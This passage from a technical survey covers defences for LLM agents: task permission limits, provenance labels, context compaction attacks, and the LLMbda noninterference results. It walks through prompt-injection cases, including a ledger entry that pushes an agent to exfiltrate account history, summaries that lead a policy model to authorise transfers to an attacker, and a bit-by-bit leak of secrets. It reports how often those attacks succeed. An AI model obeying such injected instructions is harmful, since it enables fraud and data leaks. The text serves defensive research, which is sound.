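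Even correct permissions can allow too much. They last until someone removes them, so an agent given permission to change one event on Tuesday can later delete another event on that day. The current version also has no general way to limit a purchase to less than $200. In one optional mode, a language model works out and grants missing permissions by itself. Sharma and Grossman call this mode insecure and suggest it only for experiments or where an audit trail is enough.

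### Cloudflare's limit on each task

In the Agent Access Model, Silverlock's proposal for Cloudflare, the company writes a template for each type of task and lists what that task may involve. When a task starts, software combines the template with the permissions of the person who started it and those of the agent service. If T, U and G are those three sets, the task's limit is

C = T ∩ U ∩ G

The owner of a resource can restrict it further. Suppose Alice asks for a revenue summary in the team channel, and the template permits only reading revenue and posting:

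{read revenue, post} ∩ {read revenue, pay, post} ∩ {read revenue, pay, merge, post} = {read revenue, post}

The agent can't make a payment during this task, even though Alice and the agent service both have permission to. If Bob started the same task, the agent would be limited to {post}. Neither the model nor an MCP server's request for more scopes can extend a task's limit, so a broader task needs a new authorisation.

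This formula resembles the intersection rule, but it doesn't include everyone who influenced an action. Mallory isn't one of the three parties, so C doesn't shrink when the agent reads her email, and she could still lead the agent to post a false notice in the channel. However, a task whose template allows payments could continue after the agent had read a supplier's email, whereas the intersection rule would stop it.

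Silverlock adds restrictions that tighten during the task, mainly to stop data leaving the company. He calls this the Trust Ratchet. The company decides in advance which events trigger a restriction and which permissions each restriction removes. When a tool returns protected data, the harness withholds the response from the model until every part of the system that enforces access has stopped using the old permissions and confirmed the new ones. Nobody can restore the lost permissions within the same task, even by approving an exception.

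### The reconciliation example

In Silverlock's worked example, an agent compares a payment processor's settlement report with two of the company's ledgers every night and posts the result to the finance channel. The agent is limited to ten minutes and four kinds of operation.

| Operation | When the task starts | After the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | allowed | refused |
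| Open a support case with the vendor | allowed | refused |
| Read the two ledgers | allowed | allowed |
| Post a result to the finance channel | allowed | allowed |

The task runs as follows:

1. Before the model starts, software sets the limit and issues a credential for this task alone. The harness holds its key.
2. The agent fetches the report, which company policy classes as protected. The harness keeps it from the model until the system has closed the paths to the processor and the vendor's support desk.
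3. The agent reads the ledgers. One entry contains an attacker's instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
4. The model follows the instruction. The harness refuses the support case, and the network separately blocks an attempt to connect to the same destination directly.
5. The agent posts its result, which may contain only a reconciliation status and numerical totals. It has no free-text field in which to copy the account history.

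The injection took over the model even though the credential was correct throughout. The account history stayed inside the company because the agent could no longer send it out. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination that the company had approved, a result format that allowed too much, or a connection outside the system's control.

The design doesn't guarantee that the result is true, either. Another ledger entry might contain an instruction to report that everything matches, and the agent's report would fit the permitted format even if it were false. So the company would need ordinary code to compare the totals.

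The restrictions also block useful work in this example. The support operation exists to handle exceptions, but the agent loses access to it before reading the ledgers, so it cannot open a case if it then finds a discrepancy between them and the report. It could still open a case if the report failed to arrive. To handle a discrepancy, someone would have to authorise a new task, and any protected data passed to that task would impose the same restrictions on it unless someone with authority declassified the data first. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless work and suggests using those refusals to improve future templates.

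The Agent Access Model is Cloudflare's proposal for how companies should build such a system, and Cloudflare sells network and computing services that could enforce it. Silverlock does not report testing the proposal against attackers or measuring how many legitimate tasks it would block.

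## Recording who influenced what, and how the record fails

A credential identifies who is asking for an action, whereas both kinds of label depend on a record of where the agent's information came from. A two-label policy requires a record that an email came from outside the company, and the intersection rule requires a record that Mallory sent it. If the record is wrong, the software can apply either policy correctly and still make a payment it should refuse.

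### Following data through a model

Programmers can usually trace data through ordinary code. If a line computes c = a + b, then c depends only on a and b. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* that no existing program analysis can follow data through a call to a language model. Values go into a natural-language prompt, the model processes them opaquely, and the output is code, a database query or ordinary text.

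Searching an agent's output for copied words can miss what influenced it. Suppose Alice writes a note about two approved invoices, and Mallory sends an email calling the second one urgent. The agent reads both messages and pays the second invoice first. The payment request contains no words from Mallory's email, even though the email determined the order of payment.

That is why FIDES and Conflux follow the safe rule of giving each output the labels of all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through models an open problem, and concludes that for now a system can only assume that every input influenced the output.

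Under the rule, if the agent has read fifty documents, even a one-word answer carries the labels of all fifty. This makes no difference in the design with two labels if colleagues wrote all the documents, but in the design that uses names, a single note from Bob is enough to stop payments.

### Narrowing the label to what mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost work in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). Their method gives an output only the labels of the inputs that were influential in producing it. They built one version on retrieval augmentation, in which software adds selected documents to the prompt, and another on a model that adjusts its predictions by looking up similar passages in a store of text. For comparison, they also had a model predict the right label by introspection.

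In tests with an agent, Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a more permissive label than the introspection baseline in over 85% of cases. That figure doesn't show that the more permissive labels were safe. A cautious company could remove the documents that seemed unimportant, run the model again without them and use only the new answer. If Mallory's email was among those removed, it could not directly affect the new answer's wording, although it might have affected which documents the software removed.

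Later work measures influence by degree. *GIF* (2026) slightly perturbs the numerical representation of an input passage and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is large, the software can block the flow or require someone to release the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "soft" labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. It also suggests that signed documents from a known author could justify narrower labels.

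These measurements could help a company decide what to review, but they fit poorly with permissions. Choosing between two account numbers takes only one bit of information, and the wrong choice could cost the company a lot of money. The access matrix also has no entry for a payment that Bob influenced by 3%. The company would have to set a threshold, and Mallory could try to stay below it. For payments, giving the output every input's label is still safer.

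### Text copied into a colleague's document

Even the cautious rule fails if an input's label is wrong. Suppose Mallory emails new bank details for one of the company's suppliers. Alice pastes them into a page of supplier information, and the document system records the page as hers. A week later, the agent reads the page and pays Mallory.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt rule this out with what they call a no-laundering condition. Let A(d) be the recorded authors of document d. For every document d′ that d directly draws on, the record must satisfy

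A(d′) ⊆ A(d)

Alice's page would then list Mallory as an author too. The paper states explicitly that this is an assumption about the record and that the intersection rule does not make it true.

The mistake weakens both designs, but it weakens the two-label design more. If Bob had pasted the bank details instead, a two-label policy would still have treated the page as trusted and allowed the payment. The intersection rule would have blocked the payment because Bob can't pay invoices.

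Software can satisfy the condition when the agent does the copying, because the software has access to the model's input. Copying by people is harder to track. A company's document editor could carry labels along with copied text, but it couldn't detect that Alice had retyped a number from an email on her phone. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) counts anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own text. That is a workable default, but Alice might paste an email because she wants the agent to check whether it is genuine.

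### A relay that withholds a message

The record can also be wrong even when it names the true author of every word. Suppose messages reach the agent through a forwarding service that Mallory has broken into. Alice writes "Pay invoice 1182", then writes again to say that the invoice is a duplicate and the agent shouldn't pay it. Mallory lets only the first message through. The agent pays the invoice, and the record lists only Alice as having influenced the payment.

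Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's confinement theorem assumes an accurate record of influence, and they use a gateway like this as an example where the record is inaccurate. Mallory influenced the payment by choosing which messages arrived, so she belongs in the set of influencing principals, but she wrote nothing. The same problem arises if a relay reorders two messages.

Both designs fail here because the message is trusted under one, and its only recorded author has permission under the other. The company could record the relay's operator as an author, but the operator has no permission to pay invoices, so the agent could no longer make any payment requested through that service. Marking everything from the relay as untrusted would also block those payments.

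Numbering the messages would catch some of these attacks. If Alice's own device numbers and signs each message, the agent's software can detect that message 8 is missing when message 9 arrives. It can't detect a gap if the relay withholds the latest message, so the software should confirm with Alice through another channel before making a large payment.

### A stolen account

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's theorem also assumes that authentication is reliable. If Mallory signs in with Bob's password, the record attributes everything she writes to Bob. Two labels again provide less protection than names, because Mallory can cause a payment by signing in to any employee's account rather than needing Alice's.

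Names also make cleanup easier. Once the company discovers the theft, it can suspend Bob's permissions, and Conflux will block any new action influenced by his text, even text the agent copied elsewhere before the discovery. A plain T on a document doesn't show whether Bob contributed to it, so the company would need a separate log to find the affected documents, or would have to stop trusting every document marked T.

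### Summaries that lose their sources

When a long conversation fills the model's context window, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary may combine Alice's requests, Bob's notes and Mallory's email in a few paragraphs, and the software has to decide whose text it is.

Fei and colleagues studied what happens when the software gets this wrong. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. This affects defences such as Progent, because the model that writes Progent's policy treats the latest user message as the request, and after compaction that message is the summary.

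In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent uses the summary to derive a new policy, which permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

To isolate the cause, Fei and colleagues gave the policy-writing model five inputs after attacked banking tasks from AgentDojo. GPT-4o wrote the policies, and GPT-4o mini ran the agent and wrote the summaries. The follow-up message only asked the agent to continue.

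| Input to the policy-writing model | Policy allowed something new | Policy named the attacker's account | Policy allowed the attacker's transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| User's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Summary as a user message | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Same, with the injected text removed | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 | not scored |
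| Summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

In the last row, the summaries still contained the attacker's account number, but they had no effect on the policy once the software stopped presenting them as the user's words.

Newer models did better against injected instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it, but they rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had written as ordinary data. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote them and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's own words never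 allowed it. As the agent under the summary-based policies, GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that left out the account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer, usually because they didn't restrict the recipient at all. The agent could then find the number again by rereading the poisoned item.

### A limit on judging by text alone

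Fei and colleagues also prove that no better summary or policy-writing model can fully solve this. Consider any system that decides from text alone whether to accept an account number. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts the number when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.2, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices will also accept at least 75% of forged ones.

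This extends the argument about the two identical notes to texts that are merely similar, such as a genuine notice and a forged one with a different account number.

### Carrying the user's words across

As a remedy, Fei and colleagues propose giving the policy-writing model only the user's original messages, while the agent still reads the summary. When each message arrives, the software attaches a code computed with a secret key so it can later verify that nobody has altered the text. At compaction, the software copies these messages word for word and seals the complete list in order. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the policy permits nothing.

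The test used 40 attacked episodes. With the summary as a user message and no protection, seven attacks succeeded and the agent completed nine of the user's tasks. With the protection on and the summary presented as a tool result, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. Presenting the summary as a tool result without the protection did almost as well, with no successful attacks and 18 completed tasks. However, this simpler fix loses the user's earlier instructions, and in the rent test it left the recipient unrestricted every time.

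The protection has not yet run in a production agent. It also can't help when the user has the agent take the account number from a document, unless the software can verify who wrote the document. Wrong attribution can cause problems even without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary misrepresented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

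The experiments didn't include FIDES or Conflux, but it's fairly clear that both designs would fail if the software treated the summary as Alice's text. The failure would be worse with two labels, because Mallory's email would become trusted for every action, whereas with names it would gain only Alice's permissions.

If the software instead gives the summary the combined label of everything in it, both systems remain safe, but the one that names individual readers and writers loses more of its usefulness. Before compaction, the software could build an input for Bob that left out Alice's revenue figures. Afterwards, the figures are in the same paragraph as the harmless planning notes, and only Alice may read it. The company could keep the original items or write a separate summary for each group of sources with the same readers and writers, though a two-label system would need only two summaries.

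### Leaks through the agent's choices

Labels can be correct on every document and still miss what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents that tracks these indirect flows. They illustrate the problem with a leak they found in CaMeL's label tracking. Here is a version of it for the small company, in which Bob can read the team channel but not the revenue figures:

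```
missed = true
good = true
if revenue > target then missed = false
if missed then good = false
if good then post "done" in the team channel
```

If revenue beat the target, the third line sets "missed" to false and labels it secret. The fourth line then changes nothing, so "good" stays true and public, and the agent posts "done". If revenue fell short, the third line changes nothing, so "missed" stays true and public. The fourth line then sets "good" to false, and the agent posts nothing.

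Bob can therefore tell whether the company beat its target. The software relabels a variable only when the variable changes, so it misses the information revealed by an assignment that didn't happen. The variable "good" doesn't receive a secret label in either case, so the software approves the post.

LLMbda prevents this by forbidding any branch that depends on secret data to change anything public. That rule would stop the program at the third line if revenue had beaten the target. Stopping also leaks information, but normally only one bit. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside its label tracking, so an attacker could repeat such a test to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. LLMbda includes the retry loop in the program it tracks.

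Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. Suppose the same program runs twice and only the secret inputs differ. Someone who can see only public results should then be unable to distinguish the runs, except through whether they finish. Because a language model is random, the theorem compares probabilities. If μ and ν are the distributions of visible results in the two cases, it implies

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

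Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible results, and div is the probability that a run doesn't finish. If the two versions fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, Δ is at most 0.03. If both always finish, each visible result has the same probability in both.

A proof checker has verified the theorem, which covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a task. The theorem depends on the company labeling its data sources correctly. It also models tools as part of the program, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would allow general interaction with outside systems.

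*SPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to plans that software checks before running. Each step s receives the label

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

The x's are the data the step uses, and pc is the label of whatever determined that the step would run. If a plan opens the redundancy policy only when revenue falls, the step that opens it inherits the revenue figures' label even though it doesn't use the figures. The software can then refuse to run the step if Bob can see which files the agent opens.

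This works best when the agent writes its plan in advance, because then only the steps inside the branch inherit the label. In an ordinary agent loop, the model chooses every later step after seeing the figures, so every later step depends on them. Costa and colleagues therefore expected full protection to bar the agent from most publicly visible tools once it had read a secret. These leaks mainly affect designs that name who may read the data, since trusted and untrusted labels never protected the revenue figures from Bob.

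### Who may change a label

Labels accumulate, so a useful agent needs endorsement and declassification to relax them. If Mallory's email could trigger either one, the labels would give no protection. She could write that finance had already verified her account number, and the model might endorse the number.

LLMbda's endorsement rule prevents this directly. The label after endorsement is

pc ⊔ (new integrity, original confidentiality)

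The pc term again represents whatever led the program to this step. If untrusted text influenced the decision to endorse, pc is untrusted and so is the result, regardless of the new integrity the program requested. Endorsement also keeps the original confidentiality, so endorsing a document can't reveal it to new readers. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement preserves their secrecy guarantee, and say the same theorem would cover declassification if the two parts of the label were swapped.

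Randori, the agent used to test these ideas, writes its plan and chooses its endorsements before it reads any untrusted data. It first rehearses the plan in a simulation so it can fix errors without exposure to real emails or files. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement lowered Randori's score from 36 to 30. The benchmark has only 16 banking tasks, each repeated three times, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

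Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. But in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan wouldn't contain the tool call or file read the attacker needed, so those runs are weak evidence about endorsement. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had decided to trust the file before opening it, so the attacker couldn't influence that decision, but Randori also had no chance to detect the replacement.

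Endorsing data before reading it is therefore risky for payments, and letting the model endorse it afterwards is worse. The company needs a check that can't follow instructions in the data, such as code that compares the account number with the supplier's record. If Alice approves the payment on a screen, ordinary code should fill in the payee, amount and source. A model that has read Mallory's email shouldn't write the explanation Alice relies on.

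As with CXI's releases, Alice should endorse only the account number. As a further safeguard, the company can record her by name as the author of the endorsed value and apply her permissions to it. If Bob endorsed the same number, the agent still couldn't use it for a payment.

As in the decentralised label model, the owner of the revenue figures has to agree to their declassification, and should do so through a signed-in channel that Mallory can't write to. The owner should approve the exact text the agent will post. If Alice approves only "a summary", an injected instruction could lead the model to include figures she never meant to release.
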